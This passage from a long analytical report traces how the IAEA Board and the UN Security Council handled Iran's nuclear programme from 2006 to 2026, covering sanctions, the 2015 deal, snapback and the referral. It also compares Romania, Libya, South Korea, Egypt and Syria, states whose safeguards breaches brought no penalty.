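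Russia and China also protected their trade. Russia was building a power reactor at Bushehr, and resolution 1737 exempted equipment and fuel for reactors of that type. China bought large amounts of Iranian oil, and no resolution restricted oil sales. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) notes that the Council would lift the measures if Iran suspended the work. That condition also made it easier for reluctant members to vote for them.

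The pressure weakened in 2008. US intelligence agencies had reported in December 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, which undercut the case for new sanctions. Indonesia abstained on resolution 1803. Russia would not accept further sanctions after its war with Georgia in August 2008, so resolution 1835 only repeated the earlier demands.

Two events revived the effort. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the Agency about it only days earlier. Iran claimed this notice was in time because it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007, in response to resolution 1747. The Agency replied that Iran could not change the rule on its own. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

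The United States also sought Russia's support. It had dropped plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, and in May 2010 it lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. China secured language that spared its energy investments. Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929 because they had just persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kg of enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States rejected the deal because Iran would have kept enriching uranium, and because Iran's stock had grown since Western governments first proposed the swap.

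### A programme that kept growing

The Agency's regular reports show how Iran's actions compared with the Council's demands. The figures below are for the main plant at Natanz in about November of each year. The uranium figures are running totals of gas enriched to below 5 per cent, the level used in power stations.

| Year | Centrifuges enriching | Enriched uranium gas produced so far |
|---|---|---|
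| 2006 | None (about 330 at the pilot plant) | Very little |
| 2007 | 2,950 | Under 100 kg |
| 2008 | 3,800 | 630 kg |
| 2009 | 3,900 | 1,760 kg |
| 2010 | 4,800 | 3,180 kg |
| 2011 | 6,200 | 4,920 kg |
| 2012 | 9,200 | 7,610 kg |
| 2013 | 8,800 | 10,360 kg |

A little over 1,000 kg of this gas, enriched further, would yield enough uranium for one bomb. Iran passed that level in 2009, after five resolutions demanding that it stop enriching. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges across its plants, although roughly half were not enriching. It had also used part of its stock to make more than 400 kg of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

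Sanctions may still have slowed the growth. Iran had to smuggle in special steel and carbon fibre for its centrifuges, and the UN panel of experts reported in 2012 that the bans were delaying some of these purchases. The number of working machines barely rose between 2008 and 2009, but the bans were at most part of the reason. The early centrifuges also broke down often, and Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of them around 2009 and 2010.

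The Agency was also investigating whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. In November 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published a 14-page annex on subjects such as detonators, explosives tests and fitting a warhead to a missile. The Agency judged the information to be "overall, credible". The Council passed no further sanctions resolution in response, and governments that wanted to put more pressure on Iran did so outside the Council.

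### What produced the 2015 deal

Iran and six governments (the five permanent members and Germany) agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran would run only 5,060 centrifuges, all at Natanz, for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. It would disable the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and apply the Additional Protocol again. These limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return it would get relief from the UN, American and European sanctions aimed at its nuclear programme.

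The UN sanctions did not achieve this alone. Iran had been under them since 2006 and had expanded its programme throughout. They hindered purchases and froze some assets, but Iran could still sell the oil that paid for most of its budget.

The American and European sanctions hurt Iran far more than the UN's did. At the end of 2011 the US Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank. The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil from July 2012, and SWIFT, the main international payment network, disconnected Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, its currency lost more than half its value, and its economy shrank by over 5 per cent in a year. In June 2013 Iranians elected Rouhani, the former nuclear negotiator, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. Iran reached an interim agreement in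 November.

The Council's authority helps explain why Europe joined these sanctions, but it explains less about why Asian buyers complied. The preamble of resolution 1929 noted a potential link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work. The European Union cited this passage in July 2010 when it banned new investment in Iranian oil and gas, and American officials used it to persuade foreign companies to leave Iran. The resolutions also made it easier for European governments to defend measures that harmed their own firms. China and India never accepted the American sanctions as binding, and they reduced their purchases of Iranian oil mainly to protect their banks.

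Others give more weight to a change in American policy. For years the United States had insisted that Iran stop enriching altogether. In March 2013, at secret talks in Oman, American officials indicated that they could accept a small enrichment programme under strict limits. This was three months before the more moderate Rouhani was elected president, so the change was not a response to his election. Iran had refused to give up enrichment since 2003, however much pressure it faced, and a settlement would probably have been impossible without this concession.

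Some critics of Western policy argue that the Europeans could have had a similar deal in 2005, when Iran offered to start with 3,000 centrifuges. That offer, though, was for a first stage on the way to an industrial plant, while in 2015 Iran gave up two-thirds of its installed machines and nearly all its enriched uranium. Sanctions probably account for much of that difference. But the machines it gave up had been built in defiance of the Council, and their number was one reason the United States no longer thought it realistic to demand that Iran have none.

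The best explanation is that the oil and banking sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain and the American concession gave it terms it could accept. The UN measures helped keep Russia and China on the same side as the United States within the group of six that negotiated with Iran. It is difficult to judge how much the threat of an Israeli or American attack added, since Iran had faced it for years without agreeing to limits.

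On 20 July 2015 the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which would end the six earlier resolutions but included a "snapback" clause for restoring them. In December the Board closed its investigation of Iran's past weapons work, although Iran had not answered all the Agency's questions. In January 2016 inspectors confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts, and the UN sanctions and the Board's own resolutions on Iran ended. The Board had adopted twelve such resolutions between 2003 and 2012, including the finding of non-compliance (IAEA, 2014).

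## Iran from 2018 to 2026: restored sanctions, air strikes and a divided Council

The 2015 deal operated fully for less than three years. President Trump took the United States out of it on 8 May 2018, although the Agency had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. By November the United States had restored its own sanctions on Iran's oil and banks. The Council could do nothing about the withdrawal because the United States could veto any response.

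Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. That April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, but nearly all the enrichment work required to reach that level is done by 60 per cent.

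The Agency considers about 42 kg of this uranium enough for one bomb if enriched further. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg in June 2025, enough for ten bombs by that measure (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By 2024 American officials thought Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or two, compared with about a year under the deal.

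### The finding of June 2025

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent in a declared plant does not break safeguards rules, and the Council's order to stop enriching had lapsed in January 2016. The Board based its case on much older activities. From 2019, inspectors found particles of processed uranium at several places that Iran had never declared. Their leads came partly from an archive of nuclear documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran in 2018.

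The IAEA Board set out the results in its resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the Director General, had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. All three had been part of a "structured programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept unidentified nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it, and the Agency did not know where. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in the 1990s was also unaccounted for. Grossi could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing material, mixed it with declared stock or kept it outside safeguards.

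The Board had passed five resolutions since 2020 asking Iran to explain. Iran maintained that it had declared everything, but the Board accused it of cleaning up sites and giving inaccurate explanations. Iran had also, for the second time, gone back to the old 180-day rule on declaring new plants.

The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board mentioned the highly enriched uranium only in the resolution's preamble, as a "serious concern" of the Director General. As in 2005, the Board relied on old breaches as its legal grounds, although the matter was urgent because of a newer activity that safeguards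 allowed.

Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, objects that the Board closed its investigation of Iran's past work in December 2015. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, accuses the Western governments of "selective amnesia" about that decision. But inspectors found the traces after 2015, and Iran emptied the Turquzabad site in 2018, so the Board was not simply reopening settled questions.

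The Board again put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report to the Council and expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow.

### Air strikes and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, 13 June. The United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire took hold two days later. In *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, the three countries argue that the Board's finding "paved the way" for the attacks. Israel must have prepared an operation of that size long before the vote, so the finding is unlikely to have caused it, though it may have made the attack easier to justify.

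The Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and the Agency's General Conference has since declared that attacks on safeguarded plants violate the UN Charter and the Agency's Statute. The Council did not condemn the 2025 attacks on Iran's plants. The United States, which had allowed the 1981 resolution to pass, was one of the attackers in 2025 and could have vetoed any condemnation.

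An Iranian law suspended cooperation with the Agency from 2 July 2025. Iran later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but much of the enriched uranium probably survived, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Inspectors had regularly measured that stock until June 2025. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also left inspectors unable to measure the existing stock or confirm where it was.

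### How snapback works

When the strikes came, the Council had four months left to use its simplest means of restoring sanctions, the snapback clause in Resolution 2231. The resolution, which endorsed the 2015 deal, was due to end on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) offered to seek an extension if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They judged that Iran had not done enough and began the snapback procedure on 28 August.

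| Step in resolution 2231 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another | France, Germany and the United Kingdom notify the Council on 28 August |
| The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted; if no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must | The draft fails on 19 September, with 4 in favour, 9 against and 2 abstaining |
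| If the Council adopts no such resolution within 30 days of the notice, the old resolutions apply again | The six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 return at midnight GMT on 27–28 September |

Governments that want sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto, but under snapback, which Russia and China voted for in 2015, that requirement falls on governments that want to prevent sanctions. If Russia had won over every other member except Britain, fourteen members would have voted to keep the sanctions lifted, Britain would have vetoed the resolution, and the sanctions would have returned. Russia could not have used its own veto to stop this, because there was no resolution imposing sanctions for it to block.

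The reverse veto was not needed. The United Nations recorded that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, so the draft would have been five votes short even if the three permanent members that opposed it had abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 by six months. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that this draft also failed, with 4 in favour, 9 against and 2 abstaining. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time, which is why the UN Secretariat dates their return to 27 September and the British government to the 28th.

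Iran made its main concession on 9 September 2025, during the countdown to restored UN sanctions. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed with Grossi in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Iran would apply its new internal procedures to each request for access, and technical staff would review how to inspect each plant. The Europeans did not think this was enough to stop the sanctions procedure, because the agreement set no date for visits to the bombed sites.

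Once the sanctions were back, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement but stay in the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. It formally cancelled the arrangement in November, after another critical Board resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The threat of snapback had brought at least a promise of access, which Iran withdrew after the Europeans carried out the threat. But the Europeans would have lost the power to restore sanctions three weeks later, and Iran had a strong incentive to wait until then.

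### Why Russia and China call it void

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They hold that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the Council finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue that day. Britain and France answer that the completed snapback kept resolution 2231 in force. Each side restated its position in July 2026, at the meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

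The first dispute is over whether the Europeans had the right to trigger the procedure. Iran told the Council that the Europeans had failed for years to keep their commitments and had then supported unlawful attacks on Iran. It argued in a United Nations meeting that a party that has broken an agreement cannot claim rights under it. Iran and its supporters add that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute process. The Europeans reply that they began that process in January 2020 and that Iran had exceeded the limits by then.

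In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant although it had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members, including Britain and France, held that it had lost the right to do so, and the Council took no action. Iran now applies similar reasoning to the Europeans, for whom the episode is an awkward precedent. The cases differ because the United States had openly quit the deal, while the Europeans had stayed in it but delivered less than Iran expected.

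Iran also argued that the Council decided nothing in September 2025 because its members did not agree. This is the weakest of the objections, since the clause was designed to restore the sanctions if the Council failed to agree. It required a participant to give notice and 30 days to pass, and it gave the Council no power to reject the notice. The Europeans have the better case on the wording. Their standing is less settled, because resolution 2231 does not say whether a participant that has itself fallen short of its commitments can give notice.

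No court has been asked to decide, and the UN Secretariat has acted on the European reading. It restored the sanctions committee's website and the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Each government applies or ignores the sanctions based on its own view of the law. The restored sanctions probably changed less for companies in Europe and much of Asia than sanctions did in 2006 to 2010, because American sanctions had already driven most of these companies out of Iran.

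### The war of 2026 and the report to the Council

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran fired missiles at Gulf states, and the fighting continued on and off into the autumn. The attackers again hit nuclear sites. Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* reports that Iran's delegation in Vienna counted 17 waves of strikes on safeguarded sites over the two years. One strike hit a structure 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr.

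Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the Council in July that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. The term refers to the unbroken record that inspectors build from cameras, seals and visits. The gap covered Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and the Agency judged that it could not restore the record. If Iran made centrifuges during that time and hid them, returning inspectors would have no reliable count to show that any were missing.

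The Board met in June during a fragile ceasefire. By 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, it told Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and to let inspectors check it. In the IAEA resolution of 10 June, the majority treated snapback as valid by citing Iran's duty under the Council's resolution 1737 to stop enriching uranium.

In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, it only "recalls" that they do, though some accounts, including the Arms Control Association's report on the later referral, date the finding to the 2026 meeting. The date matters to the argument about blame. The original finding came a day before the first strikes and concerned undeclared sites, so Iran's inability to admit inspectors during a war cannot have been the reason for it. The Board added the lost access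 as a further failure in June 2026.

A week after the June resolution, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad. Iran agreed to dilute its enriched uranium on site under the Agency's supervision, and the two countries agreed to discuss enrichment later. France told the Council that negotiators had 60 days to reach a final agreement. The truce soon failed, and each side blamed the other. France accused Iran of continuing to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, while Najafi said the United States had resumed its attacks three weeks after signing.

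By September inspectors had visited none of Iran's declared nuclear facilities since June. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a statement for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, adds that Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without telling the Agency exactly where it was. The four governments asked the Board to send its report to the Council. They said the Board had held back at its meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 to give Iran time, and argued that waiting had brought no improvement.

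The Board adopted their resolution, GOV/2026/61, on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against, and that one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments. The Board asked Grossi to send the Council this resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews. Support had grown from 19 votes to 23 since the original finding. The Board's membership had not changed since June 2026, so two governments that abstained then had probably decided to vote in favour. Iran's foreign ministry pointed out that about a third of the Board had not supported the resolution.

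The sponsors told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report a finding of non-compliance, as the strict reading of the Statute requires. But they had accepted the postponements for fifteen months, which fits poorly with that reading. They could answer that the Statute sets no deadline, but the Board had again used the timing as a tool of diplomacy, much as it did in 2005 and 2006.

### Whether the attacks made inspection impossible

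Iran's main defence is that no country can admit inspectors to sites that other countries are bombing. Najafi told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations but was unable to perform them. He relied on Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers events that make a treaty impossible to perform, and Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. He also quoted Grossi's report that the Agency had "decided to withdraw all of its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons". He argued that if the sites were too dangerous for the Agency, the Board could not blame Iran for keeping them closed.

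Russia and China support this argument. In their joint statement with Iran, they called the attacks unprecedented in the Agency's history and said that fighting had made normal safeguards impossible. They noted that Iran had agreed to an inspection at Bushehr in mid-September. They also objected that the draft resolution did not mention the attacks, although one of its sponsors, the United States, had taken part in them.

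The Western governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections. But they cite the Agency's position that no "current technical or nuclear safety reason" keeps its inspectors out of the damaged plants, and that they could return at short notice. The governments also hold that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement.

Iran's argument is strong for the weeks of fighting. The Agency's assurance covers conditions inside the plants, such as radiation, not the risk of another air strike. American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the September vote, so the United States was poorly placed to insist that inspectors would be safe in Iran.

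The argument is much weaker for the eight months between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the war of February 2026, when Iran also kept the bombed sites closed. The treaty rules that Najafi cited are also narrow. Article 61 applies only if something indispensable to the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and Iran's uranium, which the safeguards agreement is meant to account for, probably still exists. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use both articles to get out of a dam project with Slovakia.

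Iran could also have sent the Agency a written account of the uranium without letting inspectors in. It had a security reason to refuse, since a list of storage sites would help anyone choosing targets, but this did not make reporting impossible. Iranian leaders have treated access as something they could grant on conditions. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News on 24 September that Iran was "willing to submit ourselves to verification" as part of a diplomatic agreement, and in their joint statement Iran, Russia and China asked for guarantees against new attacks before cooperation went further.

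Najafi's other main point was that the Agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. But the Board needed only to find that the Agency could not rule out diversion. Since June 2025 the Agency has been unable to rule it out for the whole stock of highly enriched uranium, partly because of the attacks and partly because of Iran's refusals.

### A sanctions committee without a chair

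When the report arrived, the Council had been arguing for a year about whether Iran was on its agenda. On 9 June and 10 July, Russia and China had forced votes on whether to meet, and lost each by 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The votes were procedural, so neither country could use its veto. They have been much more successful at stopping the sanctions machinery from working.

Snapback revived the committee that oversees the sanctions, but Council members must agree on its chair, and Russia and China refuse to recognise that it exists. The committee could not deliver its regular 90-day reports. It also decides by consensus, so it cannot update a list of targets drawn up before the 2015 deal. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that the existing stopgap could not work for long.

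On 10 September, the day after the Board's vote, Western members called for the Iran sanctions committee to resume its full work. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the mandate of the panel of experts on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. Snapback had restored the panel's mandate for one year, until 26 September, but the Council had never managed to set the panel up. By contrast, the panel on North Korea was already working when Russia's veto closed it in 2024. The United States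 said it would now concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the list of targets updated, both of which Russia and China can block.

Snapback therefore restored the text of the sanctions without the consent of Russia and China, but both countries could still block the appointment of people to monitor the sanctions. Resolution 2231 contained no equivalent rule for the committee or the panel.

Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, although it cannot override one. At the debate on 1 October, China's delegate blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the deal, the sanctions that followed and "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". The European Union's delegate answered that no state should stop the Council from functioning, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council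 veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked Iran to let the Agency verify all its facilities and material "without any further delay". Russia disputed the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. In principle, the report gave Western members a reason to discuss Iran that did not depend on snapback, because the Board had sent it under the Agency's Statute. Russia, which had already called the referral baseless in Vienna, was not persuaded.

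In 2006 the Council imposed sanctions within eleven months of the Board's report. The Board's evidence was not obviously stronger then, since Iran had far less enriched uranium, none of it near weapon grade, and inspectors could still visit its declared plants. The main difference was that in 2006 Russia and China voted for the report and were prepared to negotiate over penalties. By 2026 they saw the United States as the main cause of the crisis, and Russia was under Western sanctions over its war in Ukraine.

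The report did not bring inspectors back either. In November Iran told the Agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Grossi suggested starting with "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). When the Board met on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim of the attacks (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

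The Council met again on 7 December to consider the Secretary-General's latest half-yearly report on resolution 2231 (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). Russia and China maintain that the resolution expired in October 2025 and that the Secretary-General should have stopped writing the reports.

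## Breaches that brought no penalty: Romania, Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria

The Board closed its case against Syria on 9 September 2026, the same day it voted to report Iran. It had reported Syria to the Council in 2011 for secretly building a nuclear reactor, but the Council never acted. The Council has also not penalised Romania, Libya, South Korea or Egypt for the undeclared nuclear work that came before the Board between 1992 and 2005. The smallest of the five breaches involved a tenth of a gram of plutonium, and the largest was a programme with bomb designs. Comparing them helps to show whether the Council spares states because their offences are small, because they cooperate or because they have powerful allies.

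### Romania and Libya, which came forward

In April 1992, during a reorganisation of the Piteşti nuclear research institute in Romania, about 100 milligrams of plutonium turned up outside the area covered by the institute's nuclear material records. Scientists had separated it in 1985, under the communist ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu. The Agency estimates that a bomb takes about 80,000 times as much. The new government asked for a special inspection "without delay", and inspectors confirmed the government's account in early May.

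Hans Blix, then Director General, still reported the matter as non-compliance. Findlay quotes Blix telling the Board that safeguards could not be expected to detect such tiny amounts, but that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously. On 17 June the Board's chair accepted that Romania had corrected the breach and asked Blix to inform the Council "for information purposes". No resolution followed, and there was little publicity. The finding probably suited Romania. ElBaradei, then an adviser to Blix, later wrote that the government wanted the inspection "to further discredit the former Communist president".

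The Board used the same formula twelve years later for Libya, whose breach was far more serious. Libya had spent more than a decade trying to develop uranium enrichment and had obtained documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced the programme on 19 December 2003 after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. British and American specialists had already visited more than ten sites without telling the Agency.

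The British and American governments planned to remove the sensitive equipment themselves. Libya insisted that the Agency verify it, and ElBaradei threatened to tell the Board that British and American interference had made verification impossible. In January 2004 the two governments and the Agency agreed that inspectors would measure and sample everything before the equipment went to the United States under Agency seal.

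In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, commended it and reported it to the Council for information only. With Iraq in mind, Libya wanted to ensure that no Council member would use the report to justify an attack. Other governments hoped that gentle treatment would encourage Iran to confess. The Council welcomed Libya's decision in a presidential statement in April, and the Board closed the case in September 2008.

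### South Korea and Egypt, which the Board never found in non-compliance

In August 2004 South Korea told the Agency that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned that in the early 1980s the institute had irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium and studied how to separate the plutonium. Between 1979 and 1981 it had also tested a chemical method of enrichment, which South Korea described only after the Agency asked about it. The government maintained that the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

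ElBaradei called the failures "a matter of serious concern", and in November the Board's chair repeated the phrase. She added that the amounts were not significant and that there was no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board adopted no resolution and sent no report to the Council. South Korea dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body. The Agency concluded in its assessment for 2007 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

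South Korea had cooperated less consistently than this outcome suggests. Goldschmidt, who headed the Department of Safeguards at the time, points out that in 1999 it denied separating plutonium, and in 2002 and 2003 it refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre. It confessed while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, when inspectors were about to gain wider access and would have been more likely to find out.

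Agency staff learned of Egypt's undeclared nuclear work from Egyptian scientific publications, not from its government, and confronted the authorities in September 2004. The work included uranium conversion, irradiation and reprocessing. All of it involved small amounts, and some was up to 40 years old. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, reported "repeated failures" to the Board in February 2005 but blamed neglect and poor oversight. The Board again made no finding.

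Two or three years later, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same research centre, Inshas. When an Agency official mentioned this publicly, Egypt's ambassador accused the Agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a full account of what inspectors had dealt with in Egypt, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. The prospect of a report could therefore influence a government even without a finding. In its statement for 2008, the Agency declared the earlier questions settled, though it had not traced the particles. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt (2009) objected that by leaving Egypt out of its intervening annual reports, the Agency had wrongly implied that the matter was resolved.

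### Syria, from a ruined reactor to 73 tonnes of uranium

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. American intelligence had concluded that it was a reactor, but the United States did not share its evidence with the Agency until April 2008. Syria insisted that the building had been a missile plant. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after clearing the ruins and putting up something else. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli bombs and refused to let the inspectors return.

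Russia and China were only part of the reason the Board took three years to make a finding. ElBaradei suspected that Western governments did not want to alienate Syria while they were trying to draw it away from Iran. An adviser to Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, told the next Director General, Yukiya Amano, that he "cannot slay too many dragons at once". Yet Western states had also pressed the Agency to request a special inspection. ElBaradei saw no clear legal basis for one, and the Agency never demanded one.

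In May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, though Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council took no action, and Syria's civil war soon made it more dangerous for inspectors to return.

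The finding was unusual because the Board relied on the Agency's best assessment rather than proof. Yousry Abushady, a section head in the Department of Safeguards, thought a reactor there was technically impossible and says he resigned in protest. The Agency could test its assessment properly only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

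Amano's assessment proved to be right. On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the Agency disclosing a store of undeclared nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste (Al-Monitor, 2026). They also confirmed that the Assad government had run a plant to make the reactor's fuel and a site to store it. Rafael Grossi told reporters that the reactor's design was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

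Other governments contributed to Syria's disclosure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had discussed a store called "Site 99", apparently the one Syria disclosed, for more than a year. Israel had bombed the entrances after Assad fell and threatened to strike again if the material stayed. The Trump administration raised the site with Syrian officials, who said they had not known about it, and then brought in the Agency. American officials expected the material to leave the country, but Syria has since said it will keep the material under Agency supervision.

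The Board terminated its 2011 resolution on 9 September, 54 days after Syria's letter. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that no member objected and that the text declared Syria no longer in non-compliance. Some questions were still open, as Britain's representative asked for more information on the origin of the uranium (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*) and the Agency was waiting for sample results. Syria has no Additional Protocol in force.

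In a statement published as the Danish Foreign Ministry's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), eight Nordic and Baltic states concluded that the Board had been right to pursue the Syrian case until it was resolved. The Board's persistence kept the questions open, but inspectors got their answers because Syria's government changed, and the Board and the Security Council played no part in that change.

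### Gravity and cooperation, or alliances

Defenders of the Board's record argue that it weighs how serious a breach was and how the state behaved afterwards. Australia made this argument for South Korea in 2004, saying that the experiments were small and short-lived and that no weapons programme lay behind them. Critics think alliances matter more. The cases of South Korea and Egypt cannot settle the argument because both explanations fit their lenient treatment. Their breaches were small and they let inspectors in, but South Korea was also an American ally and Egypt a close partner.

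Libya and Syria are better tests of whether alliances decided these cases. Libya had sought a bomb, had been an adversary of the United States for decades and had no permanent member shielding it, so if alliances were decisive, it should have been easy to penalise. It avoided a penalty because it gave up the programme. Syria's offence was also grave, but unlike Libya it obstructed inspectors for years. Judged on gravity and cooperation, it should have faced at least a demand from the Council. Russia's opposition is the most likely reason it did not.

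Russia did give a reason based on the seriousness of the breach, and it had some merit, since Syria could not make plutonium without a reactor. The 2026 discoveries weaken it. Syria still had tonnes of undeclared fuel when Russia told the Board that nothing remained to worry about, and a Council demand for access might have revealed the fuel much earlier.

The Board's decisions on Romania and South Korea are the hardest to reconcile. Romania committed a smaller breach and called in inspectors at once, yet the Board found Romania, but not South Korea, in non-compliance. American politics was part of the reason. Officials on the State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran. Their colleague John Bolton suggested reporting South Korea to the Security Council, and some suspected that he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, and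 in November the American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. Inter Press Service, citing the Washington Post, reported that South Korean officials threatened to undermine ElBaradei's bid for re-election.

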